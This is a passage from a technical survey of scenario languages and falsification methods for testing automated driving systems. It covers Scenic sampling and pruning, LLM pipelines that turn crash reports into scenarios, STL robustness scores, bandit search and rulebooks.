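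2. It turns the automaton into a planning problem for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy all the given rules. Time advances in whole steps of, say, one second, and the road becomes a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. At each step, the solver picks a change of speed for every vehicle and decides whether it moves over a lane. Additional rules forbid collisions, impossible speeds, and lane changes in consecutive steps.
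3. The solver lengthens the plan one step at a time until all the conditions have held in the right order. A plan might put `v1` in the left lane after 3 seconds, 5 m ahead of `v2` after 12, and back in its lane after 14.
4. A motion planner called FrenetiX drives each vehicle from one planned position to the next. It repeatedly generates short candidate paths, drops those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and follows the one with the lowest cost. The cars can then accelerate and steer realistically, which they can't do on a grid.
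5. A monitor checks the finished run against the automaton from the first step. If the run fails, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

The group tested RoadLogic on seven scenarios, including car-following, several overtakes and a parked car in the way. They ran each scenario ten times, and all 70 runs satisfied their descriptions. Most scenarios took minutes. Simulation used most of that time, except for an overtake in which the slower car had to keep its lane. That scenario needed a longer plan with two lane changes, and the solver became the bottleneck.

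The runs of any one scenario were very similar. The group measured similarity by dividing the number of grid cells that vehicles occupied in both of two runs by the number they occupied in either. This measure ignores timing, so two runs along the same path at very different speeds count as identical. The solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one, so most runs began in the same way. When RoadLogic instead drew parameters such as the initial distance at random before planning, the 50 attempts per scenario varied much more, but some violated the scenario description or ran out of time, especially in the overtake with the fixed lane.

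FrenetiX drove all the cars in these tests, so the results show how reliably RoadLogic produces the requested traffic, not how often a driving system fails in it. The group also found a run that satisfied the overtake description although no overtake took place. `v1` started behind `v2`, moved to the left lane and pulled ahead, and then `v2` changed into the left lane behind it. All the conditions held whenever the monitor checked them. To exclude such runs, the scenario's writer has to constrain the lane in which `v2` starts and ends. RoadLogic so far covers only part of the DSL and works on highway-like roads with few vehicles.

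### Scenic programs on Autoware

Scenic programs already specify how the other vehicles behave, so they need a link to the simulator and the driving software but no solver to plan that behavior. *VAST* describes such a link to Autoware and to AWSIM, a simulator made for Autoware.

Scenic reads roads in the OpenDRIVE format, while Autoware uses Lanelet2, in which pairs of boundary lines mark each lane. To make Lanelet2 maps usable in Scenic, VAST builds polygons from these lines, groups them into the regions that Scenic programs refer to, such as roads, intersections and crosswalks, and computes the direction of traffic. Scenic, the simulator and Autoware also normally run at their own pace, so in VAST the simulator advances by one step only when Scenic requests it. Scenic sets the ego's start and destination, and Autoware makes all the driving decisions.

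Ito and Azumi, who built VAST, tested it at an intersection where buildings hide the crossing traffic. They counted a run as hazardous if the two vehicles passed the same point less than 2 seconds apart, or if they were ever less than 3 seconds from colliding at their current speed and direction. When the other car started anywhere on its approach road after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs were hazardous. That rose to 20 of 25 with a Scenic program that placed the car near the intersection and released it as the ego vehicle arrived. The average computing time per hazardous run fell from 260 to 110 seconds. Part of the gain came from faster crossing cars, which averaged 11.5 m/s in the second set and 7.5 m/s in the first.

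They also used one scenario program to compare two versions of the ego. In one, Autoware used only its own sensors, and in the other it also received the positions of hidden road users from a shared map. The crossing driver ignored the traffic signal in both. Collisions fell from 39 in 50 runs to 20 in 50 with the shared map. The map data came straight from the simulator, without delays, lost messages or sensor errors, so a real system would probably gain less. Some of the remaining collisions happened because the ego slowed down for a distant car, and a nearer car that never yielded hit it.

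Drawing a scene took less than 0.1 seconds, even with 16 other vehicles. Each simulation run took between 103 and 155 seconds, partly because VAST restarts AWSIM and Autoware every time.

### Teams of robots

The driving languages above centre on one vehicle under test. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) presents SCSL, a language for tests in which the system under test is a team of robots, and robots may break down or leave during the run. In the paper's example, a command centre sends $n$ rovers across dangerous terrain to recover $m$ items, with $m$ smaller than $n$ because some rovers will probably be lost. The test passes if at least $m$ rovers arrive by a first deadline and at least $k$ of them return with an item by a second, where $k$ is at most $m$.

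SCSL chooses the test steps while the test is running, because nobody knows in advance which rovers will arrive first. When a rover reaches the items, the simulated command centre assigns it the next item on a list. If a rover enters a forbidden zone, SCSL removes it from the test and deletes its connections to the other participants. The remaining rovers carry on, and the pass criterion depends only on how many arrive and return.

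An SCSL test consists of small scenarios, such as approaching, loading and returning. Each has a starting condition, formulas in temporal logic, and a frame, which lists the quantities the scenario may change. If the frame is empty, the scenario only observes, and a violated formula counts as a failure of the system. If the frame contains the command centre's outputs, the test software sets those outputs so that the formulas hold. The same notation therefore covers the simulated surroundings and the requirements on the real robots. In Scenic, by contrast, the tester states the requirement on the ego separately.

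Peleska and colleagues demonstrate SCSL with a prototype on this one mission. They do not measure it against other languages.

### Writing programs from crash reports

Crash databases contain thousands of real situations that could become test scenarios, but someone has to translate each one into a scenario. The Crash Injury Research Engineering Network, a database of the US road safety agency NHTSA, has 2,538 cases, with written summaries and often sketches of the scene. The driving benchmark ScenicRules bases some of its scenarios on collision reports. Researchers have been automating the translation since at least 2019, when one system used conventional language processing to extract scenarios from police reports.

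Language models can write Scenic directly, but the output often contains syntax errors or contradictions, and models may add details that are absent from the source. To reduce these errors, ScenicNL (2024) splits the task into a chain of prompts and passes compiler errors back to the model. TARGET starts from traffic rules. Its language model fills in a structured description, software checks each part, and a search over the map finds a suitable location. TARGET produces one fixed scenario per rule.

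Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, adapt the TARGET approach to crash reports and to families of scenarios. Their Extended Scenic notation is a structured form with four parts: the environment, the road, the vehicles, and the traffic rules that the crash violated. Despite its name, the notation does not look like Scenic, and the language model never writes Scenic code.

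1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, receives the crash summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules. The prompt also contains the definition of the notation, a list of allowed values and a worked example. The model returns a draft of the form.
2. In a second prompt, the model compares the draft with the sources and corrects any entry that they do not support.
3. A conversion program standardises the wording and inserts default values for anything missing.
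4. A template turns the form into a Scenic program. It has variants for straight roads, curves, intersections and T-intersections, and it selects a CARLA map and a weather setting to match. Single values become ranges for VerifAI, so a speed of 10 m/s turns into 8 to 12 m/s.
5. Autoware drives the ego in CARLA, and a monitor checks each run against 11 California traffic rules.

Safa and colleagues sampled 100 cases and compared 50 of the model's forms with ones written by people. Overall accuracy was 99%. The entries for environment and road were all correct. Those for vehicles and violated rules scored 97% and 98%, although the abstract and the results section give these two figures in opposite order. Most errors came from vague legal wording and ambiguous arrows in the sketches. Since 97% of 50 is not a whole number, that score must count something smaller than a whole form. The percentages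 therefore don't measure how many forms were entirely correct, which matters because a single wrong entry can put a car on the wrong side of the road.

The group then generated 2,000 variations of each scenario, selected 20 representative samples, and asked two people to rate how well they matched the original crash. For the best two scenarios, one on a straight road and one at an intersection, over 80% of the ratings were "Match", the top of four grades. For T-intersections, the top two grades together made up nearly 90%. In a further comparison, the monitor and both assessors counted the same number of rule violations in four of six scenarios, and one assessor counted one fewer in each of the other two.

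### Programs that run but misstate the source

Templates and compiler feedback help ensure that a program runs, but neither checks whether it describes the right crash. Safa and colleagues point out that ScenicNL's programs may run and still not match the report. One of their own cases shows that this can happen even when the form is accurate.

In that crash, a Volkswagen Beetle was travelling west on a two-lane road in cloudy daylight. The driver of an oncoming Chevrolet fell asleep and drifted over the centre line, and the two cars collided head-on. The form records a straight two-lane road with a broken line, in cloudy daytime conditions, which matches the summary. The notation has no entry for speed, and the summary doesn't give one. The pipeline's rules would therefore set both cars to about 10 m/s, varying between 8 and 12 m/s (29 to 43 km/h). Safa and colleagues compared the simulated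 scene with the police sketch by checking the road layout, weather, vehicle positions and collision type, none of which would reveal a wrong speed.

The defaults can also change the type of crash. If a report doesn't make clear how the vehicles were moving relative to each other, the converter assumes they were travelling in opposite directions, because that is the most dangerous arrangement. The program will compile, run and probably produce a collision, but the head-on approach will have come from the converter. This may be acceptable for a falsification search, since an invented situation can still expose a real fault, but it is a problem if the tester presents the scenario as a reconstruction of the reported crash.

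The second prompt gives some protection against invented details, but it is a weak check because the same model rereads the same sketch and may misread an arrow the same way twice. Human comparison is more independent, but it uses some of the labour the pipeline is supposed to save.

Safa and colleagues also report that the scenarios consistently triggered the intended traffic violations across their 2,000 variations. Some of these violations are built into the scenario. In the T-intersection case, for example, brake failure caused the original crash, and the program forces the vehicle into the intersection to reproduce it. A violation in every run shows that the program recreated the crash, but is little evidence of how well Autoware drives.

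## How concrete scenes are drawn from a program

A Scenic program can require that a car start at least 80 m from the nearest intersection without specifying how to find such a place. Scenic has to find scenes that meet all the requirements and still follow the distribution the program defines. It mostly does this by drawing a scene at random, checking it, and starting again if the check fails. Before drawing, it removes parts of the map where every draw would fail.

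### The expression graph

According to Fremont and colleagues, Scenic's compiler turns a program into a graph called an expression forest. Each random expression is a node, with links to the expressions it depends on. To draw a scene, the sampler starts with the nodes that depend on nothing else, then works up to the expressions that depend on them. This produces the same distribution as the more obvious method of running the program from top to bottom and picking a random value wherever a distribution appears.

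For the badly parked car, these starting nodes include the ego's position, the parked car's type, and the size and sign of `badAngle`. Once the sampler has placed the ego, it can compute which part of the curb is visible and pick `spot` there. It then determines the car's width, position and orientation in the order that the car's specifiers require.

Scenic forbids branching on random values outside behaviours, so the compiler has the whole graph of random values before it draws a scene. It can then look for known geometric patterns, such as a position chosen uniformly on the road, and replace the matching node with one that draws from a smaller area.

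### Rejection sampling

When every node has a value, Scenic checks the scene against the built-in and user-defined requirements. If one fails, it discards the whole scene, including any well-placed objects, and draws all the values again. Scenic's *Scene Generation* gives two reasons for using this method, called rejection sampling. The requirements can be arbitrarily complex because the sampler only has to check them, and the surviving scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines.

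The drawback is the number of wasted draws. If a fraction $p$ of all draws is valid and the draws are independent, the first valid scene arrives at draw $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$. The average number of draws per valid scene is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The requirement to be at least 80 m from any intersection comes from a CARLA tutorial. On a road with an intersection every 200 m, only the middle 40 m of each block satisfies it, so each draw succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$ and the sampler needs five draws on average. At $p = 0.005$ it needs 200 on average, and about one scene in 20 takes 600 draws or more.

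The chance that a draw succeeds can fall exponentially with the number of objects that must meet requirements. If 12 cars each independently had an even chance of landing in a valid place, only one draw in 4,096 would succeed. Placing cars relative to one another, as the program for bumper-to-bumper traffic does, therefore takes much less computation than scattering them and requiring them to form lanes.

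Programmers can also reduce the number of rejected draws by adding a specifier that looks redundant. In a 2019 example, Fremont and colleagues wrote `Car visible`, although Scenic at that time already rejected any scene in which the ego could not see the car. Adding `visible` makes the sampler pick a position within the ego's view instead of anywhere on the map, so fewer draws fail.

External parameters go through the same loop. According to Scenic, each attempt draws new values from the external sampler. If that sampler steps through a Halton sequence, some of its evenly spread points produce rejected scenes and never reach the simulator, which leaves gaps in coverage.

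If no scene can satisfy the requirements, rejection sampling never ends. Scenic therefore limits the number of draws by default (to 2,000 in the version 2 documentation) and stops with an error when it reaches the limit. Before sampling, it also runs some simple checks for contradictions among the built-in requirements.

The sampler can reach its limit and report an error even when valid scenes exist. If one draw in 2,000 is valid and the limit is 2,000 draws, about 37% of attempts will fail this way. The author may only need to raise the limit or rewrite the program to place objects more directly.

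### Four pruning rules

Pruning reduces the number of wasted draws without changing the distribution of valid scenes. If it removes a share $s$ of all draws, every one of which the sampler would have rejected, the valid fraction rises from $p$ to $p/(1-s)$. Fremont and colleagues give four pruning rules and argue for each that it never removes a valid scene. The rules erode regions, moving their boundaries inwards by a given distance, and dilate them, moving their boundaries outwards.

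**Containment.** This rule applies to an object whose position is uniform over some region $R$ and which must lie entirely inside a region $C$, such as the road. Let $r$ be the shortest possible distance from the object's centre to its edge. The compiler then replaces $R$ with

$$R \cap \text{erode}(C, r).$$

The centre of a car 2 m wide must stay at least 1 m from each edge of the road, because if it were any closer, part of the car would be off the road whatever its angle. On a road 7 m wide, this leaves a strip 5 m wide for the centre and removes 29% of the draws.

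The strip still contains invalid positions. A 4.5 m car standing across the road needs 2.25 m on each side of its centre, so it sticks out of the road if its centre is 1.5 m from the edge. The rule keeps that point because a car parallel to the road would fit there, and the later check rejects the car if its angle makes it stick out. When the type of car is random, $r$ has to come from the narrowest type for the same reason.

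**Orientation.** Some programs limit both the angle between two objects and the distance between them. The map stores the road as polygons, each with a single traffic direction. For each polygon $P$, the compiler finds all polygons $Q_i$ whose direction is compatible with the required angle. If the objects can be at most $M$ metres apart, it replaces $P$ with

$$P \cap \text{dilate}\Big(\bigcup_i Q_i,\ M\Big).$$

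Suppose the ego must have an oncoming car within 50 m, and the ego is on a 400 m one-way street that leads into a two-way road. The ego can only be in the last 50 m of the street, since everywhere else the nearest lane in the opposite direction is more than 50 m away. More generally, if one object can be at a point $x$ in $P$, the other must be at some point $y$ in a compatible polygon, no more than $M$ away from $x$, so $x$ lies in that polygon dilated by $M$.

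Cars don't always line up exactly with the road. If each car can deviate from its road's direction by up to 5 degrees, the angle between the two cars can differ from the angle between their roads by up to 10 degrees. The compiler therefore widens the allowed range of angles by that amount before it compares polygons.

The compiler can infer a minimum width for a group of objects from the offsets between them. In the program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, the cars to the left and right of the ego's lane are offset by 3.5 m each, so the outer lanes are about 7 m apart. A polygon 5 m wide cannot hold this group, but one of the cars might stand in another polygon at most $M$ away. The size rule therefore keeps the parts of a narrow polygon that lie within $M$ of another polygon and removes the rest.

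The 2022 paper adds a reachability rule for scenarios in which something has to happen later in the run. If an object must enter a region $R$ within time $T$ and can never exceed speed $S$, it has to start within distance $D = ST$ of $R$, so the compiler can limit its starting positions to $\text{dilate}(R, D)$.

Suppose a car must reach a junction within 10 s and drives at no more than 12 m/s, so it can cover at most 120 m. If the program places the car uniformly on a 600 m stretch of road leading to the junction, the rule reduces that stretch to its last 120 m, a fifth of its length. From any of the removed starting points, the car would have failed to arrive in time even at top speed.

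Here pruning saves simulations as well as draws. Without it, four out of five runs would start too far away, and Scenic would discard them only after simulating them. Runs in the Autoware tests described earlier took between 103 and 155 seconds, so at that speed the four discarded runs would add about 7 to 10 minutes for each useful one.

When the car must also stay on the road, the compiler can measure distance along the road instead of in a straight line. This excludes points such as one on a parallel street that is 60 m from the junction but 300 m away by road. The rule depends on the speed limit being correct. If the simulator lets the car reach 14 m/s on a downhill stretch, a start 130 m away could succeed, and the rule would wrongly remove it.

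None of the four rules covers the 80 m requirement from the CARLA tutorial, so rejection sampling has to enforce it. Soft requirements cannot justify pruning either, because some valid scenes may violate them.

### What the sampler achieved in practice

In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, all the "reasonable" scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws and a few seconds to produce a valid scene. Pruning could reduce the number of draws by a factor of 3 or more.

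The same figures appear in the 2019 paper, which predates the reachability rule, so they cover only the three geometric rules applied to starting scenes. The group also chose the scenarios itself, and a program with narrower requirements could need far more draws. Scenic 3 needs more computation per draw when it has to compare detailed three-dimensional shapes.

A scene that passes every check is valid only according to Scenic's map. Grand Theft Auto V does not provide its road map, so the researchers derived an approximate one from a bird's-eye image of the game world. Some of the resulting scenes had cars on sidewalks or medians, and the researchers removed those images by hand.

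### What a soft requirement guarantees

Fremont and colleagues define `require[0.9] B` as a hard requirement that applies with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect. They note in the 2019 paper that other definitions are possible and write that this one "clearly" ensures that $B$ holds in at least 90% of scenes. Whether it does depends on when the sampler randomly chooses whether to apply the requirement.

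Suppose $B$ is true in 20% of free scenes, meaning scenes drawn without the soft requirement.

If the sampler tosses the coin once for each finished scene, then in 90% of cases it keeps drawing until $B$ holds. In the other 10% it accepts the first draw, and $B$ holds by chance in a fifth of these. The total is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92.$$

Whatever the share of free scenes with $B$, the result cannot be lower than 90%.

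If the sampler tosses the coin again at every attempt, the result changes. An attempt that satisfies $B$ always succeeds, which happens 20% of the time. An attempt that does not satisfy $B$ succeeds only if the coin switches the requirement off, which happens in $0.8 \times 0.1 = 8\%$ of attempts. The share of accepted scenes with $B$ is then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.08} \approx 0.71.$$

Repeating the toss after each rejected attempt favours scenes without $B$, because each new toss may drop the requirement. With a required probability of 0.9, $B$ holds in fewer than 90% of accepted scenes whenever it holds in fewer than about 47% of scenes sampled without the requirement.

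The Scenic tool and its formal definition treat soft requirements differently. According to the tool's documentation, the sampler decides which soft requirements to enforce before it starts drawing scenes and keeps that decision when it rejects a draw, so 92% of scenes satisfy the requirement. In the formal rules of Fremont and colleagues, each run of the program makes the decision anew at random. Runs that break an enforced requirement are discarded and the probabilities of the rest are rescaled, which gives 71%. The paper's claim of at least 90% is therefore true of the tool as documented but does not follow from the paper's formal rules.

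The stronger guarantee requires about one extra draw per scene in this example. The documented method takes $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.6$ draws on average, compared with $1/0.28 \approx 3.6$ for the repeated toss.

The stated probability is a minimum, so an author who wants $B$ in exactly 90% of training images has to set it below 0.9. Here the right value is 0.875, since $0.875 + 0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.9$. Finding it requires an estimate of how often $B$ holds in free scenes (0.2 here), which the author can get by sampling the program without the soft requirement.

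The limit on draws can also weaken the guarantee when $B$ is very rare. If one in 2,000 scenes drawn without enforcing $B$ satisfies it, about 37% of the attempts that enforce $B$ reach the limit of 2,000 draws and end in an error. A script that retries after each error triggers a new random choice of whether to enforce $B$ each time, so only about 85% of its finished scenes will satisfy $B$.

### Requirements that need a simulation

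Other probabilistic programming languages often use methods that waste fewer draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, starts from one valid scene and makes a series of small changes, accepting or rejecting each based on how probable the new scene is relative to the old one. A sampler could apply this to a starting scene, because the program contains everything needed to compute that probability. Fremont and colleagues left the question of whether this would be effective for Scenic to future work.

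Such methods are harder to apply to a requirement on the whole run, such as `require eventually ego in intersection`. Because the simulator handles the physics, Scenic cannot work backwards from the intersection to the starting positions and driver actions that lead there, and it has no gradient to show which way to move a car. Checking each small change to the scene would require a new simulation, and even a small change can alter the outcome completely, for instance if the car now arrives just after the light turns red.

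Random choices made during a run cause another difficulty because their number can vary between runs. If a behaviour draws a new braking strength at every step in which the car brakes, a run with 12 braking steps has 12 such values and a run without braking has none. Standard methods can handle this, but they need special steps to move between runs with different numbers of values.

Scenic does not build an expression graph for behaviours, so it cannot prune their random choices in advance. Scenic's source code separates plain `require` conditions, which must hold when the sampler draws the starting scene, from monitors and termination conditions, which apply only during the simulation. Expressing a condition in terms of the starting scene, where possible, is therefore more efficient, because a failed check wastes one draw instead of one simulation.

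## How a simulation run is scored

A finished run is a record of where every object was at each time step, and the monitor turns this record into a result. A pass or fail result is enough to recognise a counterexample, but it gives an active sampler little information about where to search next. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use the rule that a car must stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. Runs with top speeds of 90 and 110 km/h both pass, but the second came closer to failing and is a better place to continue the search. Subtracting the top speed from the limit gives 30 for the first run and 10 for the second. A run that reaches 130 km/h fails and scores −10.

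Most requirements are more complicated than a single limit, but testers can score them the same way by writing them in a temporal logic, which builds long requirements out of simple comparisons.

### From a formula to a number

Scenic accepts linear temporal logic for requirements on whole runs. This logic can express that something must hold always or eventually, but not how soon. Metric temporal logic, used in the right-turn test, attaches time intervals to these operators, so a rule can require a car to brake within 2 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time intervals, and its basic statements are comparisons of measured quantities, such as $d > 5$ for a distance $d$ in metres.

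The box $\Box_I$ means "at every moment in the interval $I$", and the diamond $\Diamond_I$ means "at some moment in $I$". Without an interval, they cover the rest of the run. The robustness value $\rho(\varphi, t)$ of a formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ has a recursive definition, in which each line computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) > 0,\ t) &= f(x(t)) \\
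\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\ t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2,\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2,\ t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big) \\
\rho(\Box_I\, \varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in t + I} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\Diamond_I\, \varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in t + I} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}$$

$x(t)$ stands for the recorded quantities at time $t$, and $t + I$ is the interval $I$ counted from $t$. "And" and "always" take the minimum because one violated part or moment makes the whole formula false. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one satisfied part or moment is enough to make the formula true. STL also has an "until" operator, for rules such as "the car stands still until the pedestrian has left the crossing", and its value also combines minimums and maximums.

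Suppose the distance between the ego and another car is 9.1, 6.4, 4.2 and 7.0 m at four successive steps. Under the rule "always more than 5 m", the margins are 4.1, 1.4, −0.8 and 2.0. The smallest is −0.8, so the run is a counterexample in which the two cars came 0.8 m too close.

A looser rule might let the gap fall to 5 m or less, as long as it exceeds 6 m by the next step. With time counted in steps, the formula is $\Box\,(d \le 5 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\, d > 6)$. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value at each step is the larger of the margins for "not A" and "B".

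| Step | Distance (m) | Margin over 5 m | Best margin over 6 m, this step or next | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The minimum of the last column is 1.0, so the same run satisfies this rule. Zhang and colleagues write that most specifications in industry have this form, in which an event triggers a countermeasure.

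A robustness value of zero settles nothing: a gap of exactly 5 m has the value 0 but breaks the rule $d > 5$.

The program that computes such a value can be very short. In the example on VerifAI's documentation page *Multi-Objective Falsification*, the monitor uses the recorded positions to find the smallest distance between the ego and each other vehicle, then subtracts 5. If those positions are the cars' centres, as in Scenic, two cars driving side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart would score −1.5, and the search would report ordinary traffic as a failure.

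### Where the number misleads

Because "always" takes a minimum, the score depends only on the worst moment of the run. A run in which the gap stays at 4.2 m throughout scores −0.8, the same as the run above, although the ego is too close the entire time. The score also doesn't show a search that minimises it whether a new test has made the rest of the run more dangerous. If the gap at the first step shrinks from 9.1 to 5.5 m and the closest approach stays at 4.2 m, the score does not change.

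Instead of scoring a run by its largest violation, a tester can add up the violations. Suppose one run falls 0.8 m short of the required clearance at a single step, and another falls 0.3 m short at each of five steps. The first run is worse by the largest shortfall (0.8 against 0.3), but the second is worse by the sum (1.5 against 0.8). *ScenicRules* uses the largest shortfall by default and offers the sum as an option, since the choice depends on whether a tester cares more about one close call or repeated smaller ones.

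The value also ignores timing. If a car must stop within 5 seconds, it gets the same value whether it stops after 1 second or after 4.9. Other definitions, which Zhang and colleagues mention but do not use, measure how long before the deadline the required event occurs.

A score can also be flat, meaning that it stays the same over a large part of the feature space and gives the search no direction. *ScenicRules* avoids this in its rule that the ego must stay within the drivable area. The score is the area of the car that lies outside, plus the square of the car's distance from the drivable area. Without the distance term, a car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long that has left the road completely would score 9 whether it was 1 m or 50 m away. With it, the car scores 18 at 3 m and 109 at 10 m.

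The benchmark's collision rules score a crash by the kinetic energy involved. That energy is zero in every run without contact, so a miss by 10 cm scores the same as a miss by 30 m. The search therefore has to rely on other rules, which score clearance and the time left before a collision, to move towards a crash.

### Quantities in different units

Zhang and colleagues discuss a rule that if the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must be moving faster than 20 km/h. Its robustness value is

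$$\min_t\, \max\big(4000 - \text{rpm}(t),\ \text{speed}(t) - 20\big).$$

Suppose the engine runs at 3,000 rpm, which is 1,000 below its threshold, while the car does 60 km/h, which is 40 above its threshold. The value is the larger margin, 1,000. If the next test slows the car to 25 km/h at the same engine speed, the value is still 1,000, although the car is much closer to breaking the speed condition. At 60 km/h, the car's speed has no effect on the value until the engine exceeds 3,960 rpm, 40 rpm below its threshold. If an engineer records revolutions per hour instead, the engine threshold becomes 240,000 and the car's speed has no effect until the engine is less than 1 rpm below that threshold, although the car behaves exactly as before.

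Some researchers have replaced the maximum and minimum with addition and multiplication, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem and that no fixed pair of operations is likely to. They propose keeping the two values separate. When a rule requires two things at once, such as a speed below 135 km/h and an engine speed below 4,780 rpm, a run that breaks either part breaks the rule. Their algorithm therefore runs a separate search for each part and chooses which one to continue in each round.

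This decision is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the coins between trying out all the machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Here the machines are the two searches, and the payout is what Zhang and colleagues call the hill-climbing gain:

$$\frac{\text{largest value so far} - \text{latest value}}{\text{largest value so far}}.$$

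If one search has reduced the speed margin from 90 to 45 km/h, its gain is 0.5, and it would be the same in metres per second. If the other has reduced the engine margin from 2,000 to 1,500 rpm, its gain is 0.25. The bandit algorithm then tends to continue the speed search, but it returns to the engine search from time to time in case it has become more promising.

An if-then rule is harder to falsify because the search must find a single moment at which both parts fail. For the rule on engine speed, the car must be going 20 km/h or less while the engine is above 4,000 rpm. When the algorithm works on the speed part, it counts only the moments at which the engine is already above 4,000 rpm. This helps if each part is easy to break on its own. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm in a run, there are no moments to count, so the run gives the search no guidance.

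Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated models of an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, and a magnet held in the air by a neural network controller. They compared it with Breach, an established falsification tool, and both searched with the same evolutionary optimiser. For each specification, they made 30 attempts with different random seeds. They also multiplied one output of the model, and the matching constants in the specification, by various factors, which is equivalent to changing the output's units.

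The effect was largest for the rule above on speed and engine speed. The table gives the average number of successes in 30 attempts across five versions of that rule, with speed limits from 133 to 137 km/h. The bandit results are for the variant that performed better overall.

| Factor applied to speed | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
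| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

An engineer might try to fix the units by hand by multiplying the speed by 10, which gives the two quantities similar sizes. With this factor, Breach almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues found that it was trying to push the engine above 4,780 rpm, which this model cannot do. Suppose the car is at 100 km/h, with a limit of 135 km/h, and the engine is at 4,500 rpm. In the original units, the margins are 35 for the car's speed and 280 for the engine, so the minimum directs the search towards higher car speed. After the rescaling they are 350 and 280, so the minimum directs the search towards higher rpm. Similar sizes therefore do not prevent this failure if the smaller margin belongs to a condition that the system cannot break.

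On the unscaled benchmarks, the bandit method had more successes on average than Breach for all 11 groups of specifications. The gain was modest for the fuel controller, where successes in one group rose from 14.4 to 16.4. Breach could be faster when a change of units happened to favour the right quantity. For one transmission rule, it succeeded every time and took 57 seconds on average, while the bandit method succeeded 29.4 times out of 30 and took 80 seconds. The 2019 version of the bandit method handles only rules with two parts, and none of the three test systems is a vehicle in traffic.

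### Ranking several requirements

A driving system has many requirements and sometimes cannot meet them all. *ScenicRules* describes a Waymo car in Austin that was driving beside a bike lane when a scooter rider fell onto the road in front of it. To avoid hitting the rider, the car broke a lane rule by swerving into the next lane, and it nearly entered oncoming traffic. Many driving benchmarks give each requirement a weight and add up the penalties, but unless the weights are chosen carefully, enough small infractions can outweigh a collision.

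Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, propose priorities instead. They used the method to specify how cars should behave at nuTonomy, the self-driving company where they worked. They define a rule as a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation, whereas a larger robustness value is better. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number might be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its greatest excess. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still scores better if it brakes.

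A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $x$ violates some higher-priority rule less than $y$ does.

In one of their examples, a car has no time to stop before an obstacle and must either stay in its lane and hit it or cross a double solid line to avoid it. Crossing violates the rule about the line, but it is the better outcome because the rule against collisions has a higher priority. If the other lane contains an oncoming vehicle, both choices end in a collision. A rulebook can give a higher priority to avoiding collisions that are the ego's fault than to avoiding those that others cause, in which case the car should stay in its lane and hit the obstacle.

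The order doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle closely within its own lane or leave the lane and keep well clear. If the rulebook leaves lane keeping and clearance unranked, these two outcomes are unranked too. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because regulators can agree on a few basic priorities and developers or individual countries can add more later. They prove that adding priorities, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others never reverse an existing strict preference between outcomes.

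An active sampler needs a number, however, and some of the ScenicRules researchers had already introduced one, the error value, in 2024. Each rule $r$ has the weight $2^{m_r}$, where $m_r$ is the number of rules with a lower priority. The error value of a run is the sum of the weights of all the rules it violates:

$$E = \sum_{r\ \text{violated}} 2^{m_r}.$$

In the example in *ScenicRules*, "no collision" is at the top of a rulebook with three rules below it, so its weight is $2^3 = 8$. The second rule has two rules below it, so its weight is $2^2 = 4$. The two rules at the bottom, one of which is "right clearance", have none below them, so each has a weight of $2^0 = 1$. A run that violates only "no collision" and "right clearance" has an error value of $8 + 1 = 9$.

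When penalties are powers of two, the penalty for breaking a rule is always larger than the combined penalty for breaking all the rules below it. Here a collision has a penalty of 8 and the other three violations total 6, so small infractions cannot outweigh a collision.

The error value depends on which rules a run breaks, not on how badly, so a scrape at walking pace and a crash at 80 km/h both add 8. It also ranks some outcomes that the rulebook leaves unranked. Suppose rule A has priority over rule B, and rule C has no priority relation to either. A, B and C then get weights of 2, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks only A scores worse than one that breaks only C, even though the rulebook doesn't rank A above C.

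In VerifAI, a monitor can instead return a separate value for each requirement, along with a graph of the requirements' priorities. A bandit sampler uses both to choose the next test.

### The ScenicRules benchmark

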